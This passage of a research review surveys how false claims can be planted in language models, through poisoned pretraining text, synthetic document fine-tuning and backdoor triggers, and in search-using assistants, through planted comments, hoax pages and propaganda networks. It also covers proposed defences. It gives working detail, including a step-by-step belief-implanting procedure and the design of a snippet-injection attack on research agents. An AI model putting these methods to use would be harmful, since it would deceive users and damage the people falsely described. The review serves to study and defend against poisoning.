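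The model's task is also much easier, because it has to learn only one reaction to one string, and any nonsense counts as success. A false belief about a journalist's employer, by contrast, has to appear when users ask about him in words that no planted page used. The company experiments suggest that this difference matters. The largest model in Graf and colleagues' study was trained on slightly more planted tokens than the 13-billion-parameter model, but its preference moved by only 11 points.

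Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The comparison with a trigger fits best for people who barely appear online. If such a person has a rare surname, few genuine pages compete with the false ones, much as with an invented phrase. The number of false pages may then matter more than their share of the whole corpus.

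### Biographies of invented people

The most direct evidence on individuals comes from a privacy study, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which inserted biographies of invented people into pretraining text. One described Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona. Each biography gave nine details, such as nationality, birthday and email address, and appeared up to 256 times. The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

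When the prompt repeated most of a biography, the 8-billion model trained on the smaller corpus supplied the missing detail with close to 100 per cent accuracy after only 16 copies. That is roughly 1,600 tokens, based on an average of about 98 across all types of inserted text. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name, as a user's question normally would. Models also learned some details better than others, so a model could learn a person's birthplace from a page without learning their occupation.

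The researchers then replaced exact copies with reworded versions. The models could still answer questions, and with many repetitions the 8-billion-parameter model recalled more when given only a name than it had with exact copies. Models might therefore learn a false story better from sites that each word it differently than from sites that copy one article.

Wei and colleagues also found that the same number of copies left a weaker memory when the corpus was larger, which seems to contradict the finding that planting a trigger takes a near-constant number of examples. Part of the explanation may be that Souly and colleagues gave the most text to the largest models, which learn from fewer examples, whereas Wei and colleagues gave a model of the same size five times as much text. But triggers also worked about equally well when models of one size were trained on up to four times as much text,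 so it probably also matters that a trigger is simpler to learn.

Since the people were invented, no other page contradicted their biographies. The study therefore measures how easily a model learns a new claim, and provides little evidence about replacing one it has already learned.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Slocum and colleagues made models abandon things they already knew. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, follows a procedure that researchers at Anthropic had published earlier in 2025:

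1. Write an account, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true, with background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news reports, textbooks and academic papers, and suggest ideas for each kind.
3. Have it write the documents, criticise them and revise them.
4. Put a short marker in front of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
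5. Train a finished chatbot to predict this text, as in pretraining.

The marker and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim too often. Without them, a model that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio tended to mention the drug when answering loosely related questions, such as how American regulators assess treatments for rare diseases.

To find how many documents it takes to make a model believe a claim, the researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Models typically began to believe the claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens at about 500 tokens per document. For absurd claims, belief kept increasing beyond 10,000 documents.

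When the researchers repeated a smaller set of documents but kept the total amount of training fixed, belief in the more plausible claims stayed about the same. For one absurd claim, however, belief fell from 80 to 50 per cent when they used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000.

Sutradhar and Roger saw diminishing returns sooner. They trained a model on 40 false facts. Its belief rate rose from 8 per cent with one document per fact to 28 per cent with 100, but reached only 32 per cent with 500. They wanted the model to accept facts in its prompt, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Slocum and colleagues.

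### How much plausibility matters

Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 claims into four groups:

- events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which its training text could not contradict;
- false accounts of earlier events, such as Dustin Johnson's supposed refusal to join LIV Golf;
- technical claims that sound right but are wrong;
- claims that contradict basic science or history.

The last group was by far the hardest to plant. The researchers also looked for a way to predict success. The untrained model's ratings of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a poor predictor. The probability it gave to the false option in a two-choice question was a much better one, explaining nearly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests.

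One of the earlier events was a vote in Kansas in August 2022 on removing abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters rejected the proposal, with 59 per cent against. In the planted story, it passed by 52 to 48. The trained model still gave this result after the researchers warned it that its fine-tuning had contained something false. When a second model argued that such a narrow win could not have changed the law at once, the trained model defended the story with planted details about turnout in rural counties.

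The researchers also tested whether they could detect the false claims from the model's hidden states. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones. The classifiers caught most of the planted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. This kind of test can therefore fail to distinguish a plausible false claim from something the model learned normally.

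Across three open model families with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the planted claims stayed level or rose with model size. Belief was also strong in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made almost no difference, and models changed their position during reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

A false claim about who employs an ordinary journalist is about as plausible as the claim about Johnson, and it might take even fewer documents to plant because far fewer pages contradict it. Slocum and colleagues did not test claims about anyone so obscure.

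### Repeating a claim and acting on it

A model can learn to state a false claim without using it in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues showed this by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 but making them less varied. Models trained on rewordings of a single account did about as well on direct questions as models trained on many kinds of document, but much worse on indirect tasks.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on short, repetitive false statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. They used 1,000 statements per fact. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases.

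The researchers then used the models' answers in a guessing game with eight cities on a board. In each of seven questions, the model had to answer whether a country's capital was among four of the cities. A fixed rule picked the city that best matched the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements.

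The rule explains part of this gap, because it can correct one wrong answer in seven. But the smallest model also tended not to adopt the false capital on single questions that distinguished it from the true one. It gave the answer that fit the false capital 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 28 per cent for models trained on true statements.

Some game results switched to the false capital even though the model still preferred the true one. With 500 statements per fact, two small models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model's result switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the other model. False pages may therefore affect how a chatbot reasons about someone even if it correctly tells him where he works.

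Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages containing the misleading posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. Then they asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

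Models trained on the misleading posts mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. They did so in 7 of 9 public briefings. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson. Across three repeats of the training, the count ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12. Some models did not reproduce the figure of 183 but still reported the arrests. A model trained on false articles about a person might likewise repeat the accusation without the invented details.

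### Comparing the doses

The table lists the experiments in order of the number of planted tokens per claim. Several of the counts are estimates worked out from the published designs.

| Experiment | Planted tokens per claim | Share of training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 8-billion model | 1,600 | under 0.00001% | Near-perfect recall of an invented person's details when the prompt gives most of the biography |
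| Churina and colleagues | 1,900 | about 2% | First visible shift towards false answers |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfire posts | 4,500 | 1.76% | False claim in 15 of 36 answers |
| Souly and colleagues, 13-billion model | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after a trigger phrase |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3-billion model | 520,000 | 0.001% | Preference up 11.2 points, or 2.3 after fine-tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | about 0.001% | Preference still measurable after chatbot training |
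| Slocum and colleagues | 1–5 million | 50% | Belief emerges, most easily for plausible claims |

None of these experiments planted a false claim about a private person on scattered web pages. Their doses also can't be compared directly, because the tests differ too much in difficulty. Completing a biography when the prompt contains most of the answer is much easier than defending a false claim in an argument.

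The second row comes from *Layer of Truth*, in which Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested what happens when true and false text compete. They further trained models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 general facts, such as which animal runs fastest. In each run, a fixed share of the statements gave a plausible wrong answer.

| False share of the statements | False answers afterwards |
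|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and up to about 64% |

When the text was evenly split between true and false, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time, probably because their original pretraining supported the true one. Pretraining would provide much less support for an obscure person's true employer. The models' preferences tended to change suddenly after long periods of staying the same. When all the text was false, a shift became visible after about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 1,900 per fact.

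### Late training and scattered pages

The smallest amounts of planted text that changed an existing belief came late in training and made up a large share of the data at that stage. Churina and colleagues trained only on their 52 facts. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, half of the documents supported the false claim, so a typical weight update used about four of these documents. By contrast, at Graf and colleagues' lowest rate, one token in 100,000 came from planted text.

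The timing of a text in pretraining greatly affects how much of it a model retains. Wei and colleagues trained several 1-billion-parameter models, each with the inserted texts in only one part of pretraining. A model given the texts only in the first quarter had not retained them by the end, while one given them only in the last quarter retained more than a model given them throughout. A false page that appears only early in training may therefore have no lasting effect on the model.

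Souly and colleagues found that packing many planted documents into the same training update made each one less effective, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a behaviour. Pages scattered throughout pretraining provide those separate updates, and some of the pages will fall near the end.

Slocum and colleagues planted the claim in a finished chatbot and tested it straight afterwards, so no later training could weaken the belief. Fake web pages, by contrast, are scattered among true pages that can counteract them throughout pretraining, and the developer then fine-tunes the model into a chatbot. The study's 2,000 to 10,000 documents are therefore not an estimate of how many web pages an impostor would need. That number could be higher for a well-documented person, or lower for someone about whom the model knows almost nothing.

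Updating an existing model with newly collected web text is closer to the concentrated case. If dozens of sites publish a false story shortly before such an update, the story will appear late in the model's training. It would still be a tiny share of the new text, far below the shares that Churina and colleagues tested.

Counting whole pages also overstates how much text supports a false claim. A thousand ArchZine articles of 500 tokens each would contain 500,000 tokens, almost as many as Graf and colleagues planted in their largest model at the lowest rate. But an article about horoscopes connects Kayser-Bril with the magazine only through the byline and perhaps a line of biography. If those take up 20 tokens per article, the thousand articles contain 20,000 tokens that support the false claim. The smallest amount planted in the company experiments was larger, and it moved a very small model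 by three points. Each mention of Kayser-Bril may count for more, though, because his name is much rarer than Citroen's. A chatbot that searches the web could also repeat the claim after reading just one of those pages.

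## How assistants that search the web repeat planted pages

Retrieval poisoning means planting text where search software will fetch it, to change a model's answer. The planted text competes only with the few other pages that the software fetches for the same question, not with everything else written about its subject.

### From question to answer

Companies publish few details of how their assistants search, but most products follow roughly these steps:

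1. The software decides whether to search at all. If it doesn't, the model answers from stored knowledge.
2. A model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
3. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a short extract called a snippet.
4. The software opens some of the pages, or takes only their snippets, and cuts the text to a fixed length.
5. A model writes an answer from that text, usually with links to some of the pages.

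A false page can gain an advantage at every step after the first. If a user's question is based on a false claim, the assistant's search queries probably will be too, and pages that repeat the claim will match them best. Ranking depends partly on how well a page matches the query, and a forger can write a title that matches it exactly. The genuine article may be missing from the results because its publisher blocks AI crawlers. When Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools on articles from 20 news publishers, the tools made up some links and cited syndicated or copied versions of some articles.

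In the last step, the model may use a page even when it has reason not to. In *The SMeL Test*, Reddit texts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro should have ignored influenced 57 to 67 per cent of its summaries.

The links in an answer are only a rough guide to where its claims came from. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study from Washington University in St. Louis of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The study found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine of the claims. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a few were fabricated. Google replied that an overview sometimes combines several pages, and that its software may run related searches the user never sees.

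### Five texts among millions

The best-known laboratory attack, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), was on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for it. The researchers took a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts and, for each question they targeted, added five texts written to produce a false answer. The model gave that answer to 97 per cent of the targeted questions. Five texts are about 0.0002 per cent of the database, but the model reads only the few texts that the search selects, and most of those could be false.

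*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts retrieved. If a system retrieves five relevant texts, the attack could succeed with three false ones but would usually fail with two. A search for a private person's employer may find only one or two true pages, so two or three false ones might be enough.

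The database also made the attack easier, because anything the researchers added became searchable at once. On the open web, an attacker can publish a page but can't make a search engine return it.

### A thirteen-word comment

One way round this is to add text to a page that search engines already return. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), of Cornell Tech, tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents break a question into many searches and write a report with sources. The researchers gave them 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding Mexican food in Austin, Texas. The agents wrote their own searches, which an outsider could not predict, but on almost every topic some Reddit threads, videos and other pages that take public contributions came up for several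 questions.

For each topic and agent, the researchers chose the public page that came up most often and wrote about 13 words recommending a product, service or restaurant that doesn't exist. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added these words to the end of the page's snippet, leaving the real page unchanged. A typical snippet has about 25 words, so the addition made up roughly a third of what the agent could read of that page.

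The chance that a report mentions the invented name is

P(mentioned) = P(page returned) × P(mentioned | page returned)

The table gives each part for the three open-source agents, as percentages.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| Report mentioned the invented name, if the page was returned | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |
| Report mentioned the invented name, all questions | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |

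According to the paper's summary, 38 to 51 per cent of reports cite the planted text. The detailed results show that this range excludes every question for which the page never came up. The overall success rate was 22 to 37 per cent, still very high for a single sentence on a single page.

Some topics were much easier to manipulate than others. When their searches returned the altered page, the agents recommended an invented alternative to the American roadside assistance club AAA in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0 to 30 per cent. The attack could not start on weight-loss supplements because the searches returned too few recurring public pages.

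Surrounding the planted text with more genuine material helped only a little. In another test, the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. When one of these threads came up, 30 to 53 per cent of reports mentioned the invented name, even though the planted words made up less than 4 per cent of the text the agents retrieved.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so a current one might be harder to fool. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, which would have meant putting false text on the live web, but counted their sources instead. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1 per cent of its 5,157 citations from platforms such as Reddit and YouTube, while OpenAI's agent took 0.4 per cent of its 748. Google's agent therefore seems much more likely to repeat a planted comment, unless OpenAI's reads such pages without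 citing them.

After an early version of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already trying this there and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then adapted 460 questions from similar forums and had their software plant a recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM mentioned the compound in 46 reports, or 10 per cent. It usually left the compound out because its search never returned a page with the planted text. In the 99 cases where the search did return one, nearly half of the reports mentioned the compound.

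The Cornell experiments promoted things nobody had heard of, so no page contradicted the claims. More pages would contradict an accusation against a well-known person, but perhaps not one against somebody obscure.

### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tried the simplest form of planting on the live web by publishing a false article on his own website, which gets little traffic. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that someone had told him a post on a person's own site could be enough to change what chatbots say. His article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", ranked him first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. It also listed some real colleagues, with their permission.

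Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were presenting Germain as a champion when asked about the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude didn't search, searched but didn't find the page, or found it and discounted it.

The chatbots in the test must have found the new page by searching, because a day is far too short for a page to reach a model through training. Schneier (2026) discusses the test in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a title that wrongly suggests the page reached them through training.

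The test also used a very easy topic. *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, published by Gizmodo, notes that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in the subject. Hardly anyone had looked for hot-dog-eating technology journalists, so hardly anyone had written about them, and Germain's page was the only one in the data void. The test shows that a stranger could probably get an assistant to credit a real person with an award, a hobby or a lawsuit that no other page mentions, but not that one page could change an answer about a journalist's employer if several established sites named the right one.

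News coverage can also fill a void. On 25 February, a reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, that described the article as deliberately fake and gave an accurate account of the experiment. By then, a search could find news coverage. Even so, the answer began by calling Germain the "current reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion".

### A disease with no true pages

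In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and posted false papers about it as preprints, which are papers put online before review. She tried to make the fraud obvious to professionals. According to *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*, an article in *Nature*, she chose the name because no eye condition would be called a mania, which is a psychiatric term. The papers' supposed author, Izgubljenovic, worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, neither of which exists.

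Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all described a nonexistent disease as real. One answer attributed it to blue light from screens and said it affected one person in 90,000.

Either search or training could explain these answers, and the wording of the question affects which is more likely. A search for bixonimania by name can find only pages that mention it, and before the hoax became known, those were the false papers and anything that relied on them. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that in 2025 ChatGPT might also have suggested the disease to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Plenty of genuine medical pages cover those symptoms, so a search would have been less likely to find the false papers. By then, the false papers had been online long enough to enter training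 data.

A few preprints would be a tiny amount of text compared with what was planted in the training experiments. But an invented word, like a trigger phrase, has no genuine pages competing with the planted ones. To find out whether the models had learned the claims in training, someone would have had to ask them about the symptoms with search switched off, before the developers updated them.

A chatbot can avoid making up facts when it lacks information. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software. Ahrefs invented a brand called Xarumei and asked AI products about it, including leading questions about a defective product and a sales spike that never existed. In the first phase, two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly, and Gemini often refused to treat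 the brand as real because it found no trace of it. Perplexity failed about 40 per cent of the questions, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. No page described the defect or the spike, so the failures in this phase were mostly hallucinations or mix-ups.

### A president's false death

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes summaries above the search results, falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, even though few people have more pages about them than he does. It also said that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies and that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had recommended unconventional treatments. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) traces the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members had planted fake news to mislead AI systems.

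The query was "when did trump die of rabies", and of all the pages about Trump, only the hoax contained an answer. Data voids depend on the question as much as on the person. A neutral question about Trump's health would have brought up a lot of current news.

The summary cited a false article on WKNA49, a site whose name sounds like a local television station, and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. The ABC News link made it look as though a major broadcaster had confirmed Trump's death. The software supplied this false attribution itself, so the planted page did not have to impersonate ABC News.

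The OECD's entry, which is partly AI-generated, attributes the error to hallucination and poisoned training. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* also calls it a hallucination, but says the chatbot was not entirely at fault because it had picked up planted material from the web. Web search is the cause that best fits the evidence, since the summary linked to the false article. The OECD also listed the incident on 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death, which is probably too soon for training to be the cause. Removing the page from the search index should therefore correct the error.

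### Shops that imitate a brand

Companies face a more profitable form of impersonation, in which a fake shop uses a brand's name and pictures to take customers' money or card details. When a chatbot recommends the shop, its operators get free advertising.

In September 2026 Podqi, a firm that protects brands from counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. It collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. Risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*).

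Podqi has a commercial interest in these numbers, since its customers are brands that worry about fakes, and its own researchers decided which sites were risky. Their broad definition covered shops that pose as the brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains, which are harmless until somebody buys them. An answer counted even if the chatbot mentioned a risky site only to warn against it.

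Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, gives the breakdown. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 per cent recommended it, 34 per cent listed it without comment, and 9 per cent advised the shopper to stay away. About 9 per cent of all answers included such a site, so roughly one answer in twenty recommended one:

0.09 × 0.57 ≈ 0.05

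Risky links appeared about twice as often for small companies as for well-known ones, as expected from the data-void explanation. They appeared in 16 per cent of answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery, and some of the brands had no regional shops. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

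Some of these errors were hallucinations that did not come from any web page, such as regional shops the chatbots invented. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* explains that models often give web addresses that nobody has registered, and that a criminal can register one and put a fake login page there. The chatbot's mistake then sends people to that page.

Netcraft, a security company, also found that being well known does not always protect an organisation. When a user asked Perplexity for the login address of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, the top link was a free Google Sites page that imitated the bank's, and the real site was further down. Even where there is no data void, a fake page can succeed by outranking the real one, and a thief needs only one visit to steal a user's password.

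Fake shops can also take the place of a company's official website after the company closes. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next, so it no longer had an official website. Futurism reports that ChatGPT then recommended cloned shops when asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags. Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that discovered this, thinks the scammers were exploiting the lack of an official site. The same could happen to a charity that merges or a newspaper that shuts down.

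In Podqi's test, the share of answers that included risky sites fell from 12 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the second. Google and OpenAI replied that they were still improving accuracy and protection against fraud, and Perplexity pointed to its high scores in independent tests. It is unclear whether any of them changed anything between the rounds. Podqi used its own questions, so the results don't measure how many real shoppers saw a fake shop or lost money.

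Other marketing firms report more dramatic results. In September 2026 Fractl, a digital marketing agency, announced that AI models had recommended a company it had invented in up to 100 per cent of test runs, though that figure describes only the worst case. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), Fractl also found that about half of the recommended brands changed when it asked the same question twice. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what most users see.

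### The dispute over the Pravda network

The longest argument about planted pages concerns the pro-Russian Pravda network. A NewsGuard report reproduced by the AI Incident Database counts 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. The sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and do no reporting of their own. One site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for the suspected tactic of publishing for large language models (LLMs).

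On 6 March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. NewsGuard had asked them about 15 false stories that the network spread between April 2022 and February 2025, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of answers.

NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the subject. Four days after the audit, it launched a service that supplies AI companies with data on foreign influence campaigns, so that their models can avoid repeating those campaigns' claims (NewsGuard, 2025). That doesn't make the audit wrong, but it makes independent tests more valuable.

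*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with 13 questions on 22 April 2025. Researchers put each question to each assistant four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and received 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini.

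The researchers also counted links to Pravda sites and found them in 34 answers (8 per cent), nearly all from Copilot. The links were concentrated in answers to narrow questions.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Details that appeared only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

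The researchers conclude that data voids explain most of the effect. Pravda links appeared where mainstream outlets had published nothing, for example on supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. If grooming had worked, the researchers argue, the links would have appeared across all types of question. A user would see one only if they asked a very specific question about a neglected subject and the chatbot's safeguards also failed.

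The study objects that NewsGuard did not publish all its audit questions or fully explain how it scored the answers, that the questions were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and that the audit did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. These objections are reasonable, and the gap between 33 and 5 per cent is too large to be due to chance. But the study tested only four of the ten chatbots, and more than half of its questions were different, so it is not a straightforward repeat of the audit.

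The study's argument against grooming is weaker than its figures. A network that publishes millions of articles on obscure subjects will fill many data voids, and it may be doing so on purpose. If so, the links would still follow the pattern in the table. The study concedes that somebody could create data voids artificially. Both explanations can be true of the same answer, because grooming is a claim about the publisher's intention, while a data void explains why the page comes up in a search. Lawfare separates accidental cases, in which a false story spreads through so many sites that it ends up in search results, from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems, but a list of links can't show which of these happened.

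Neither study established whether Pravda's articles had changed what any model learned in training. A cited link shows only that the assistant found the page through search. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because excluding Pravda's domains from training text, as the *TildeOpen LLM* team did, would not stop a search engine connected to the model from fetching the network's pages.

Counting links to the Pravda network's own sites can also underestimate its reach. Investigators from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst found the network's articles cited on Wikipedia and X (DFRLab, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*). A chatbot that took a claim from a Wikipedia article that cites the network would cite Wikipedia, and a count of Pravda links would miss it.

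A link can do some harm even in an answer that rejects the claim. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, four used the link to support a falsehood. Only one of the other 30 identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third of those 30 presented it as one side of conflicting reports. A reader could easily take the site for an ordinary news outlet.

### Later tests and changes

Later results have been closer to those of the second study. In November 2025, an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a retest, which it calls anecdotal, using some of NewsGuard's questions. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false stories and linked to fact-checkers.

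In the largest recent comparison, NPR worked with NewsGuard in July 2026 to test six chatbots with 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NewsGuard's involvement makes this result more convincing, because the company sells a protection service and does not gain sales when chatbots do well.

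One of the leading questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. A false assumption in the question therefore doesn't always produce a false answer, at least when news organisations have covered the real event widely, as they did here.

NPR also tested ordinary search, counting a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. This is close to a direct test for a data void. Chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Summaries may fail more often partly because they are short, which gives a model less room to discuss its sources, but the companies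 reveal too little about how they produce them to be sure.

The same report further supports the data-void explanation. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Claude, which had resisted the hot-dog article, cited state-aligned sources more often in answers where it failed to debunk a story than in answers where it succeeded. This is only a correlation, and the stories with the most propaganda may also have had the fewest honest reports.

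In one case, a network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. When asked about the claim, Meta AI said it came from a 2025 report by *Le Point*, which had published no such report. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it could find no confirmation from either government. A reader who stopped before that point could have believed both the story and its source, and even one who doubted the story could have thought less of *Le Point* for publishing it.

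Some companies changed their products after seeing the results. Bing no longer produces a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft, and Google has updated some of its answers. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. DuckDuckGo made a similar objection and said that it continuously fixes answers that users flag. NPR reports no general change to how any of these companies choose sources. Fixing individual answers works for stories that journalists test but does little for a private person whose name only a landlord or an employer will look up.

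Well-funded groups are still filling gaps in what web searches can find. A supposedly American think tank with Israeli funding published about a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days in 2026. The 73 reports it published in one two-day period had no bylines. An advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid that firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts, according to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) presents the reports as an attempt to change chatbots' answers, but does not measure whether any answer changed. A simple test would be to ask several chatbots about the subjects of the reports, note which sites they cite, and ask again with the think tank's domain excluded from the search.

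## Filtering, signatures and source checks

A search company can exclude a dubious site only after somebody has noticed it. Other checks can work earlier, when a developer builds a training set, when a publisher releases a page, or when search software chooses pages for an answer. Each check covers only some of the four kinds of contamination (impostor pages, invented quotations, facts about a namesake, and false claims by strangers), and few have measured results.

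### Comments and changed pages

To catch planted comments, which filters that score whole pages tend to miss, Graf and colleagues propose three remedies:

- extraction software could separate comments from the article and either delete them or filter them more strictly;
- developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account;
- developers could compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier.

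The researchers tested none of them, but their figures suggest that the second would remove little text. Comments appear on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages, and 23 per cent of those pages accept anonymous posts, so the rule would affect about 0.8 per cent of crawled pages. Deleting every comment would remove more, because posts are the main content of a forum.

Comparing crawls conflicts with how the Olmo team handles near-copies of a page. The team keeps only the newest, so a version with a planted comment would replace an earlier clean one. Keeping the oldest would lose newspapers' corrections to their articles. But comparing crawls could also reveal that a domain has changed owners, as when a non-profit's old site filled up with generic blog posts.

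Website owners can act before any crawler arrives. WordPress, a popular publishing program, runs 85.2 per cent of the pages with comments. Graf and colleagues installed private copies with default settings and found that their scripts could post without logging in. A stricter default would prevent this on many new sites.

All of these measures deal with text that outsiders add to somebody else's page, usually a false claim or an invented quotation. They would not have stopped ArchZine, which published its own articles.

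### Checking claims against a database

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ottawa, capital of, Canada". Software can convert a sentence into this form and look for a match.

Alber and colleagues tested such a check in medicine, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. They put medical misinformation into a training set at a rate of 0.001 per cent. Harmful completions rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The researchers then used biomedical knowledge graphs to screen the model's answers. The screen caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful ones (its recall), and 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). The review also gives an F1 score, which combines the two:

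F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It reports 85.7 per cent, although these two figures give 86.3, so one of the three is probably slightly wrong.

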